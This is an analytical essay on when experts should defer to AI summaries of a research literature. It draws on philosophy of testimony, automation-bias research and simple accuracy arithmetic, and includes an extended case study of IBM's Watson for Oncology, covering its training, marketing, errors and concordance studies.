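# When experts cannot check what an AI says about a research literature: how they decide whether to defer

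## Why a claim about a whole literature is hard to check

Doctors, researchers and policy analysts now ask AI systems what the research on a question shows. The answer may draw on hundreds of studies, far more than the person asking has time to read. Such an answer is a literature-scale claim, a statement about what a whole body of research shows, and no single source can confirm it. The person asking has to decide whether to defer to the claim, which means accepting it because of who or what makes it, without assessing the evidence themselves.

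Suppose a physician asks an AI system which of two drugs to prescribe, and it answers that, across 200 studies, drug A is better than drug B for elderly patients. Reading all 200 papers to check this would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, even at 30 minutes a paper, which is quick for a clinical trial. No practising doctor will spend that long on one question about one kind of patient, and a doctor who did would still know only what those 200 papers contain.

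### Four ways the claim can fail

The claim about drug A can go wrong in four ways:

1. A cited source does not exist.
2. The source exists but does not say what the AI attributes to it.
3. The source says it, but the study is weak: too few patients, no proper comparison group, too short a follow-up.
4. The set of sources is incomplete, or the AI has weighed them unfairly.

A physician can look for invented, misreported and weak studies one paper at a time, and checking a random sample of the citations gives a fair idea of the rest. This doesn't reveal whether the set is incomplete or badly weighed, because that fault does not lie in any one paper. Suppose that 130 of the 200 studies favour drug A and 70 favour drug B, but the AI's search missed 60 others, all of which favour drug B. The full count is 130 against 130. Every one of the 200 citations is still real, accurate and respectable,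 so a physician who spent the 100 hours checking them would become more confident in a false conclusion.

Counting studies is a crude way to weigh them. A reader also has to decide whether one large trial in 65-year-olds should outweigh three small ones in 85-year-olds, and whether five papers on the same group of patients count as five studies or as one. These judgments require a knowledge of the field that people who need to ask an AI usually lack.

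More explanation from the AI may not help much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful to a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever form the explanation takes. A list of 200 references, for example, lets the physician verify 200 small statements but not the claim about the literature as a whole.

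The physician would need a record of what the system looked for, what it found and what it left out. Developers often do not publish the equivalent even for AI systems built to do research. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems, most of them in computing. They warn that a machine-written claim may rest on a hallucinated citation, a weak comparison or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

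### Why deferring can be rational

It can still be reasonable for the physician to accept the answer. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He defends such beliefs by considering a case in which one person, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and another, B, has none but has good reasons to think that A does. B's reasons support the belief that A has carried out the inquiry that the question needs. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p itself, since the case for p grows no stronger when B finds out that A has made it. But they can still justify B's belief in p, even if B could never conduct the inquiry or follow A's reasoning.

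The case for deferring to others rests largely on the alternative being worse. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. If deferring were irrational, people would also become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them would hold evidence for a shrinking share of what they believe. Scientists also rely on evidence they don't hold themselves. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced.

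But the formula applies only if the chain of appeals ends with someone who possesses the evidence. With a human specialist, the physician has a fair idea of what supports an opinion: years of training, regular reading, and colleagues who would object. With an AI system, the physician often cannot tell whether the software retrieved 200 papers in full, skimmed their abstracts, or repeated a sentence from an old review. If it repeated a good review, the chain ends with the reviewers, and the physician is deferring to human experts as usual. If it composed a new synthesis, perhaps no one has ever weighed those 200 studies together. Whether or not a machine can "have reasons" in Hardwig's sense, the physician needs some ground for thinking that the process behind the answer follows the evidence.

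Hardwig also grants that a layperson may refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Otherwise, in Hardwig's view, laypeople should not make up their own minds, because experts should judge their objections, however good those objections seem. A physician is not quite a layperson here, because they know how to read a trial and they know the patient. But they don't know this particular literature, so it is not obvious how far Hardwig's advice applies to them.

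### Goldman's list, with an AI as the adviser

In a later paper Hardwig called trust in experts "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that such trust need not be blind. The problem goes back to Plato, who has Socrates ask whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice must choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each kind of evidence differs when the adviser is an AI rather than a human expert.

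Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument on its merits, because many of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But novices can watch how experts debate, and if one rebuts every point while the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, this is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are doubtful signs, since a skilled debater can have both without knowing the subject. An AI system produces smooth prose whether or not the content is sound. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent wording conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. With a single AI answer, there is also no opposing expert, so a physician has no exchange of rebuttals to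 judge.

Agreement seems easier to come by. The physician can put the question to a second AI system, and if it too favours drug A, that looks like confirmation. Goldman's analysis shows when it is. Let H be the claim that drug A is better. When a first adviser X asserts H, the physician should multiply the odds of H by the probability that X asserts it if it is true, divided by the probability that X asserts it if it is false. When a second adviser Y agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

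P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false)

Y's agreement with X adds nothing if Y is just as likely to agree when H is false as when it is true. Suppose X asserts H 90% of the time when H is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, X's assertion raises the probability of H to 75%. If Y echoes X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, Y's agreement leaves the probability at 75%. If Y instead assesses H independently, with the same error rates as X, its agreement raises the probability to 90%. Two AI systems that were trained on much the same text and retrieve the same few reviews are probably closer to the echoing case.

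In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the principle that agreement without independence is worthless, and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. His doubt has some merit, because a doctor who adopts a colleague's view may have chosen that colleague carefully, and the choice is then evidence too. It is harder to see an equivalent of that choice when two AI systems share a flaw because they share their sources.

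Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods that the examiners accept. The closest equivalents for an AI system are test scores, regulatory approvals and the names of institutions. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, came with the name of a famous cancer hospital. A medical degree covers many abilities that tend to go together in people, so someone who passed the examinations can presumably also search a database and notice that a trial excluded people over 75. The same inference is less reliable for software, which may answer examination questions very well and still miss a quarter of the studies on drug A.

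An AI has no career to protect, but its developer's interest in pleasing customers and perhaps advertisers could bias its answers. Bias can also come from the studies themselves. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the maker of drug A paid for most of the 200 studies, an AI summary based on their conclusions alone will repeat their bias, and the physician may never see who paid.

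Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can later check some claims that only experts could assess at first. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse for a given day in 2130, but anyone can see on that day whether it happens. The physician can never check the claim about drug A this way, because even twenty patients who do well on drug A might have done as well on drug B. An AI's track record may also belong to a version of the software that the developer has since replaced.

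A good track record can show that a system is right nine times in ten, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. Credentials and, for the most part, an adviser's interests have the same limit, because they only help a physician decide how far to trust the adviser in general. A physician who wants to reject particular answers needs some sign specific to each answer.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

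Engineers draw a similar distinction, between trust and reliance. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. A doctor who distrusts a system may still rely on it for lack of time.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In overtrust, trust exceeds the system's capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. In distrust, trust falls short of the system's capability. Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is whether they trust a particular function or moment rather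 than the system as a whole. A physician who rightly believes that an AI is 90% accurate overall is well calibrated. But if they trust it equally when it looks up a dose and when it weighs 200 studies, their trust has low specificity and will not help them decide which answers to doubt.

Appropriate reliance, the corresponding standard for behaviour, means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person who always follows a highly accurate system will perform well but is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcomes and judging it by the strategy behind it. On the second view, always accepting a very accurate system's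 answers may be sensible for someone who cannot tell which ones are wrong. Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to evidence against it. Researchers in aviation described it first. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) distinguish omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The physician makes an omission error if the AI's answer leaves out that drug A causes falls and the physician does not look, and a commission error if they prescribe drug A because the answer wrongly favours it.

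Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine imaginary patients in a simulated system, with one genuine prescribing error hidden in each case. Without alerts, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the error and flagged a safe drug instead, students missed the real error in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe drug in 64.3%. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available in the system. Checking an alert took a minute or two, so people can over-rely on software even when a check doesn't take 100 hours.

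### When overriding beats accepting everything

How good does a person's judgement have to be before it improves on the AI's? Let the AI be right with probability p. The person wrongly rejects a share u of its right answers, and corrects a share o of its wrong ones. Right final answers then come from two places: right AI answers that the person keeps, p(1 − u), and wrong ones that the person corrects, (1 − p)o. So

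accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

Someone who always accepts the AI's answer has accuracy p, which is the full-deference baseline. Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)o − pu, so the person beats full deference only if

(1 − p)o > pu

Correcting a claim here requires reaching the right conclusion as well as rejecting the wrong one. A physician who rightly doubts that drug A is better than drug B, but concludes that drug B is better, is still wrong if the two work equally well.

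Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and a physician rejects 5% of its right answers (u = 0.05) and catches 30% of its wrong ones (o = 0.3). The physician's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, which is lower than the 0.9 they would get by accepting every answer. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, rejecting 5% of the right answers lowers accuracy more than catching 30% of the wrong ones raises it.

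Rearranging the condition gives o/u > p/(1 − p). The person must correct a wrong answer more readily than they spoil a right one, by a factor greater than the odds that the AI is right. Those odds climb steeply:

| AI accuracy (p) | Ratio o/u must exceed | If u = 0.05, o must exceed | If o = 0.3, u must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.033 |
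| 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 99 | impossible | 0.003 |

The more accurate the AI, the more selective a physician must be in overriding it. If the AI is 99% accurate, a physician who rejects one in twenty of its right answers loses more right answers than they could gain by correcting all its errors.

Most literature-scale claims have no answer key, so p is usually a guess. The test also treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the physician in the worked example is worth having, since ten times 0.03 is well above 0.045. Accuracy is still the natural place to start, because a person who falls below the baseline needs an argument like this to justify overriding the AI.

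*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI outperformed the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone. The average loss is not inevitable, since it disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

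*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for estimating u and o. In its ten datasets, which include skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of false headlines, the AI was right 77% of the time. People at first disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of all cases, and switched to its answer in only 34% of these. They at first disagreed with a wrong AI in 13% of all cases, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of these. If people who agreed with the AI from the start kept their answers, u is about 0.18 and o about 0.45. Accuracy is then between 73% and 74%, a few points below what people would have achieved by always deferring. This is rough arithmetic on averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI. But overall, people in these experiments tended to be stubborn, and lost more correct answers by rejecting the AI's advice than they saved.

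One remedy is to ask for human judgement only where the AI is unsure, since p is lower there and the condition is easier to meet. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test with 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Seeing the AI's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not.

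*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a better result from teams in which people answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams got 81.7% right. People alone got little more than a third right, and even a perfect choice of the better AI for each question would have got about three quarters. People rarely overrode the AIs, as they should under the test, and gave an answer that differed from both only 7.7% of the time. But in most cases where the teamwork succeeded, a person started with a wrong answer and switched to a right one that an AI had suggested. That works when a person can recognise the right answer on seeing it, and the physician cannot recognise the balance of 200 studies in this way.

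## Watson for Oncology: what doctors thought they were consulting

Several years before chatbots became common, cancer doctors had to decide whether to trust a machine's reading of the research. IBM sold them Watson for Oncology as a way to apply the whole cancer literature to one patient. Many users were wrong about where its advice came from, and so about which answers they had most reason to doubt.

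### From a quiz show to the clinic

IBM built the first Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it beat the show's best human player. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind it, warned colleagues that it worked by finding word patterns and predicting trivia answers, and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reports that his colleagues listened politely and went on promoting Watson for medicine, law and finance.

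On 22 March 2012, IBM announced that it would train Watson in oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a renowned hospital in New York (FitzGerald, 2012, *IBM, NYC hospital training Watson supercomputer in cancer*). In its own announcement, the hospital described a tool that would combine treatment guidelines, published research and its doctors' experience, and promised users a "detailed record of the data and evidence used to reach the recommendations". Mark Kris, who helped lead the work at the hospital, said doctors elsewhere needed such a tool because 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialised centres, where new findings can take years to arrive.

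IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in about 2014, for between $200 and $1,000 per patient. These prices come from *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. By then, only two American hospitals had adopted it, but it sold better in Asia. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported in 2016 that 21 Chinese hospitals planned to use it.

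In September 2017, IBM said Watson for Oncology had reached more than 50 hospitals and 14,000 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation*. By July 2018 it was reporting 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients, figures Morris (2018) quotes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*. The 2018 figures overstate Watson for Oncology's reach because they include IBM's genomics products. Kim (2018), in *AI and Healthcare*, put its reach at a little over 150 hospitals and other organisations in 11 countries.

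Song (2019) reported that by June 2019 Watson for Oncology was quickly losing popularity in Korean hospitals. IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and, according to Lohr, shelved Watson for Oncology too.

### How a recommendation came about

At the start of a consultation, the software extracted some of the patient's details from the medical record, such as age, test results and cancer stage, and the doctor checked these and added others. Staff at hospitals that had not linked Watson to their records had to type everything in. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in details, and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson".

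The screen then showed treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) or red (not recommended), each with articles. According to a description by Rosalind McDougall, quoted by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela in *Ethics of medical AI*, the articles sat under two tabs. One held articles that Sloan Kettering doctors had picked as support for the treatment. The other held articles that the software had found by searching for literature relevant to the case.

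Sloan Kettering's doctors had decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments such a patient should get. The literature search ran separately, but a doctor looking at this screen could easily assume that the articles had produced the colours. Scientific American calls the product "essentially Memorial Sloan Kettering in a portable box". *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani 2022), a review funded by IBM, likewise describes a "recommended" treatment as one that follows Sloan Kettering's preferred approach. According to McDougall, the software also ranked options by figures for disease-free survival, so published results may have affected their order.

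The trainers searched for articles after choosing a treatment, so the articles were weaker evidence than they looked. Someone looking for a study to support a treatment they have already chosen will often find one, even if the treatment is a poor choice, so by Goldman's test for agreement the study adds little. If the trainers could find such a study for 95% of their good recommendations and 85% of their bad ones, a doctor who was 80% confident in a recommendation should be just under 82% confident after seeing the study.

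The colours could also fall behind the research. Kris told the STAT reporters that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, after a conference presentation. Updating Watson took longer, because the trainers had to add new literature and new cases. In the meantime, a search could in principle have found the new study and displayed it beside the old advice.

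The reporters also sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three Sloan Kettering oncologists. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a patient's cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that this seldom cures such patients and had not, in his experience, helped them live longer. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, complained that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence". But the software needed an answer for each kind of patient, so the doctors continued. A large body of research supported some of their answers, but many lacked that support.

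A green label based on several large trials therefore looked the same as one based on the judgement of three people. The system was also not trained on outcomes, so it could not learn that patients who got one treatment had outlived those who got another.

The judgement of three specialists may still be useful. Andrew Seidman, who led the session, argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias". A doctor who has never treated a rare cancer might reasonably want to know what Seidman would do. But the display made an expert's opinion about a patient look like a claim based on the literature as a whole.

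### "A worldwide consultation"

Few users seem to have seen Watson's advice as one hospital's opinion. K. Adam Lee, medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter, said that the team there described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". A nurse at the hospital said that it drew on 300 oncology journals, textbooks and a national clinical database, and that Sloan Kettering supplied the clinical information. Robert Garrett, chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the product, called its information "global". He understood that the database recorded how clinicians around the world treat colon cancer and which approaches had worked best.

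Kim, a manager at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, wrote that Watson for Oncology searched thousands of patients' medical records and genetic profiles. Bumrungrad had been using the system for two years and was, by Kim's account, the first hospital in the world to launch it.

These descriptions had some basis. The software had access to more than 300 journals, and the Jupiter nurse mentioned Sloan Kettering. The mistake was to suppose that the journals determined the advice, and IBM encouraged this belief. When STAT reporters asked Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, whether training by a single hospital had biased the product, DiSanzo replied, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later claimed that DiSanzo had been talking about Watson in general. The statement was wrong about Watson for Oncology, because storing more articles could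 not offset the preferences of the doctors who chose the recommendations.

The specialist press gave cancer doctors a similar description. In 2017, the ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* described a system that learned a patient's data and then searched the literature to prioritise treatments, though a caption mentioned that Sloan Kettering curated the evidence.

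Even if Watson's advice was good, users had reason to care whose advice it was. A Florida oncologist who finds that Watson agrees with a treatment plan has in effect heard from a few New York specialists who read much the same American guidelines. Their agreement is some evidence for the plan, but much weaker evidence than agreement from doctors around the world, whose training and patients differ.

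Doctors who know that the advice comes from one wealthy American hospital also know to look hardest at cases where local patients, drugs or prices differ. In Taiwan, for example, oncologists often give lower doses to limit side effects. Researchers in South Korea reported that national insurance did not pay for the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors who trusted the system because they thought it was global would have had no special reason to check for such problems, although many noticed them anyway.

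### How far different hospitals deferred

Doctors at UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The hospital had no cancer specialists, so generalists with little or no cancer training treated its cancer patients. The figure comes from Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad and whose company majority-owned UB Songdo, so it is not independent.

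Chen's own oncologists in Bangkok found the system much less useful. They had customised it to fit their practice, which for stomach cancer followed Japanese guidelines, and then saw little point in having it repeat their own rules. Chen considered this modified version very valuable in Ulaanbaatar, so the generalists there were probably deferring to specialists in Bangkok as well as in New York.

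Watson played a minor role at Jupiter. When the reporters visited, the oncologists entered the case of a 73-year-old with lung cancer, and Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen they had already chosen. Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists, said the attached articles made him more confident in the choice but that he learned nothing new from them. If this was typical, the phrase "worldwide consultation" probably affected patients' beliefs more than doctors' prescriptions.

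Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, which introduced Watson in January 2017, used it mainly when its doctors disagreed or a case seemed suitable. Dr Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon there, told Korea Biomedical Review that a consultation took 20 to 30 minutes (*Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea*, 2017). Kang first explained his planned treatment to the patient, then compared it with Watson's plan and took any difference as a reason to look more closely. He also checked whether a drug was available and affordable in Korea, since a first choice that cost 10 million won (nearly $9,000) might not be feasible.

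Gil Medical Center, another Korean hospital, used the system to change who deferred to whom. Patients sat in a room with five doctors and a television screen that displayed Watson's output. Dr Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said that junior doctors could see data that might prove their seniors wrong, such as survival rates next to the recommended treatment. Lee thought it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pressing for a different treatment.

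Published survival figures are a better reason for choosing a treatment than a colleague's age, but the senior doctor would be just as humiliated whether right or wrong. A senior doctor who rejected a green option because it suited American patients better than Korean ones would have had to explain this in front of the patient, while the screen showed a number in the option's favor. The junior doctors were now deferring to specialists in New York they had never met instead of a specialist they knew.

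### Dr Kang and the taxane

Kang told the STAT reporters he was puzzled that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for breast cancer patients whose disease had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only when the cancer had reached the nodes. He looked at the study Watson offered in support, and it showed that the taxane was effective, but in patients whose cancer had spread to their lymph nodes.

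The study may have been sound and Watson may have presented it accurately, but it did not support the recommendation for Kang's patient. Checking that the citation was real and accurate would not have revealed the problem. Such a mismatch is unsurprising when one process chooses the treatment and another supplies the articles. A program can match an article to a drug and a type of cancer but miss the fact about the patient that determines whether the article applies.

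The recommendation may still have been right despite the mismatch. Sloan Kettering's doctors may have had a good reason to give taxanes to some patients with clear lymph nodes, such as other signs that the cancer was likely to return. They may equally have made a mistake when training Watson, or the software may have misapplied its training. Kang needed the trainers' reasoning to tell which had happened, but he could not get it from Watson. The record of evidence that Sloan Kettering had promised in 2012 was supposed to provide it. Emani found that other users had the same complaint and wanted an explanation of how the system scored and ranked treatments before they would feel comfortable trusting it.

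Kang found a reason to doubt one particular answer by reading the article with a specialist's knowledge of when doctors use taxanes. Credentials and track records cannot provide that kind of reason. Whether current tools make such checking easier depends on how closely their citations are tied to their answers.

### The internal documents

STAT's second investigation, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018), draws on slides that Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, had presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. It reports that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden mostly blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, which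 were patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many the system needed.

In one example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a prominent warning that the drug can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Norden also noted that Sloan Kettering's recommendations sometimes differed from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines, which doctors often consult.

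Customers had complained too. Jupiter had described Watson to its patients as a worldwide consultation, but one of its doctors told IBM executives that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and in the hope that it would improve, and could not use it for most cases.

Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's system testing, and that no real patient had received it. The hospital added that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. IBM said it had improved the product through feedback and 11 software releases in the past year. A year later Nathan Levitan, a chief medical officer at IBM, gave a fuller defence in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*. He said there had been isolated errors among tens of thousands of correct recommendations, and that IBM's checks had caught them before they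 reached a patient.

STAT found no mention in the slides of any patient coming to harm. Morris restated this as a claim that no patients were harmed, which a lack of reports can't establish. Levitan's defence is also hard to reconcile with the slides on one point. If customers found some of the bad recommendations, IBM's checks had not caught them all first. The customers may have found them with test cases, or rejected them before treating anyone, but in either case doctors outside IBM caught the errors. Norden referred to "multiple examples" and Levitan to "isolated" errors, but neither gave a count that would let a hospital estimate how often Watson was wrong.

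IBM had a reasonable argument for using synthetic cases. Standards of care in oncology change fast, so a system trained on old records would learn outdated treatments, along with any peculiarities of the patients Sloan Kettering had seen. Sloan Kettering said that the project had started with historical cases in 2014 and that IBM had then judged synthetic ones more suitable. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want some validation that the invented patients resembled real ones. But the same few doctors supplied both the cases and the answers, so even a larger set of realistic patients would have reflected their preferences just as much.

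IBM's description of the training to buyers is harder to defend. In February 2017, its website implied that Watson compared patients with thousands of historical cases. About two months before the slides came out, John Kelly, a senior IBM executive, said that Watson had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their results. By 2019, Levitan was presenting the absence of historical records as an advantage. Ross and Swetlitz report in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* that an IBM executive was discussing plans to add real patient data to the product on the morning STAT published the slides.

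### What a hospital without specialists could gain

The doctors in Ulaanbaatar may still have been right to follow Watson. Their alternative was a generalist's own judgement, so the question is which was right more often. Suppose the generalists would have chosen a suitable treatment for 50 patients in 100, and Watson for 75. Following every recommendation would then give 25 more patients a suitable treatment, though another 25 would still get the wrong one. To do better than this by overriding Watson in some cases, the doctors would have to correct a share of its wrong answers more than three times as large as the share of its right answers they replaced with wrong ones. Doctors with little cancer training could hardly expect to manage that on questions of which drug works best.

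Some evidence suggests that inexperienced users benefited. Emani reports that medical students in Taipei who used Watson did better on a colon cancer assessment than more experienced students who searched for information in traditional ways. Oncologists who tried the system in Mexico thought it might be especially valuable for trainees and for clinics short of specialists. Kim made a similar case for China, where primary care doctors often treat cancer. But IBM funded Emani's review, Kim's hospital was an early customer, and the students' assessment did not measure whether patients lived longer. When the STAT reporters investigated in 2017, IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors or patients.

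So the 75 in the example is a guess, and a hospital like UB Songdo had no good way to replace it with a measurement. Di Nucci and colleagues ask how a health system without oncologists could assess Watson. Such a system has no experts of its own whose opinions it could compare with the advice. They also worry that poorer countries might come under pressure to accept outside authority, or spend money on licences that would do more good in medical training. In practice, a hospital without oncologists had to rely on Sloan Kettering's reputation. That reputation was good evidence about Sloan Kettering's doctors, but weaker evidence about software that one or two of them had trained for each type of cancer.

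A generalist could still have caught some errors. A doctor with no training in oncology can read the warning on a box of bevacizumab and see that it rules out a patient who is bleeding heavily, and this kind of check would rarely lead them to reject a good recommendation. The taxane recommendation would have been harder to judge. A careful generalist might have noticed that the attached study was about patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes but, unlike Kang, would not have had a plan of their own to go back to when they doubted the recommendation.

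## Watson for Oncology: agreement with doctors as evidence

Hospitals that considered buying Watson wanted to know how often its advice was right. Nobody had measured this, so IBM and its customers measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson agreed with human doctors. Researchers give the same cases to Watson and to a hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment, and count how often the board's choice is among the options Watson accepts. In 2017 these studies made up most of the public research on Watson. According to Scientific American, all but one of the studies then available came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

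### How agreement at Manipal reached 93%

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, which used Watson. In December 2016 the surgeon S. P. Somashekhar told a symposium in San Antonio that Watson had agreed with Manipal's board of 12 to 15 oncologists in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* also reports that he put agreement at nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for those that had. It was 68% for triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target, and 35% for cancers described as HER2-negative, which lack one of them.

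These numbers cannot all describe the same comparison, because no weighted average of 80% and 45% can reach 90%. IBM's blog post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* suggests an explanation. Staff first compared Watson's advice with the board's original treatment choices, and the two agreed in 73% of cases. The board then looked at cases again in light of newer research, and agreement rose to 90%. The 80% and 45% figures would fit the first comparison if four in five patients had cancer that had not spread, since they would then average 73%.

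The full study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported that Watson and the board agreed in 93% of cases in the end. The board did not see Watson's advice during its second review, but it reviewed only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, a critique of the paper, points out that agreement could therefore only stay the same or rise. Watson and the board agreed on about 466 cases at first and about 593 in the end. If the board had also reconsidered the first 466 and switched to disagreeing with Watson in a tenth of them, the final figure would have been about 86%.

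The definition of agreement was also generous. A case counted as agreement if the board's treatment was among Watson's green ("recommended") or orange ("for consideration") options. In the first comparison, the board's choice was green in only 46% of cases. Coiera notes that the paper does not give the length of the orange list, and a long enough list would contain almost any reasonable treatment. Two senior trainees had read the records and decided what to enter into Watson, so they may deserve some of the credit for the agreement.

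The definition of agreement also matters when researchers pool studies. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. Watson agreed with the doctors in 81.5% of cases when both green and orange options counted as agreement, and in 52.7% when only green options did. The higher figure leaves out the largest study, of 656 Korean patients with colon cancer, because it did not report orange options separately from rejected ones. With orange options included, agreement ranged from 89% for breast cancer to 58% for stomach cancer.

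### Why agreement fell in Denmark

Zhou and colleagues included no unpublished studies, so their average omits any hospital that tried Watson, disliked the results and never wrote them up. Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, was one such hospital. In 2017 its oncologists tested Watson on 31 invented patients and fully agreed with its advice for about 33% of them. They found the advice for another third acceptable, though not what they would have chosen, and the rest seriously flawed. The hospital decided not to buy the system. Leif Jensen, director of the centre that includes the oncology department, told the STAT reporters that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large studies from Europe and elsewhere.

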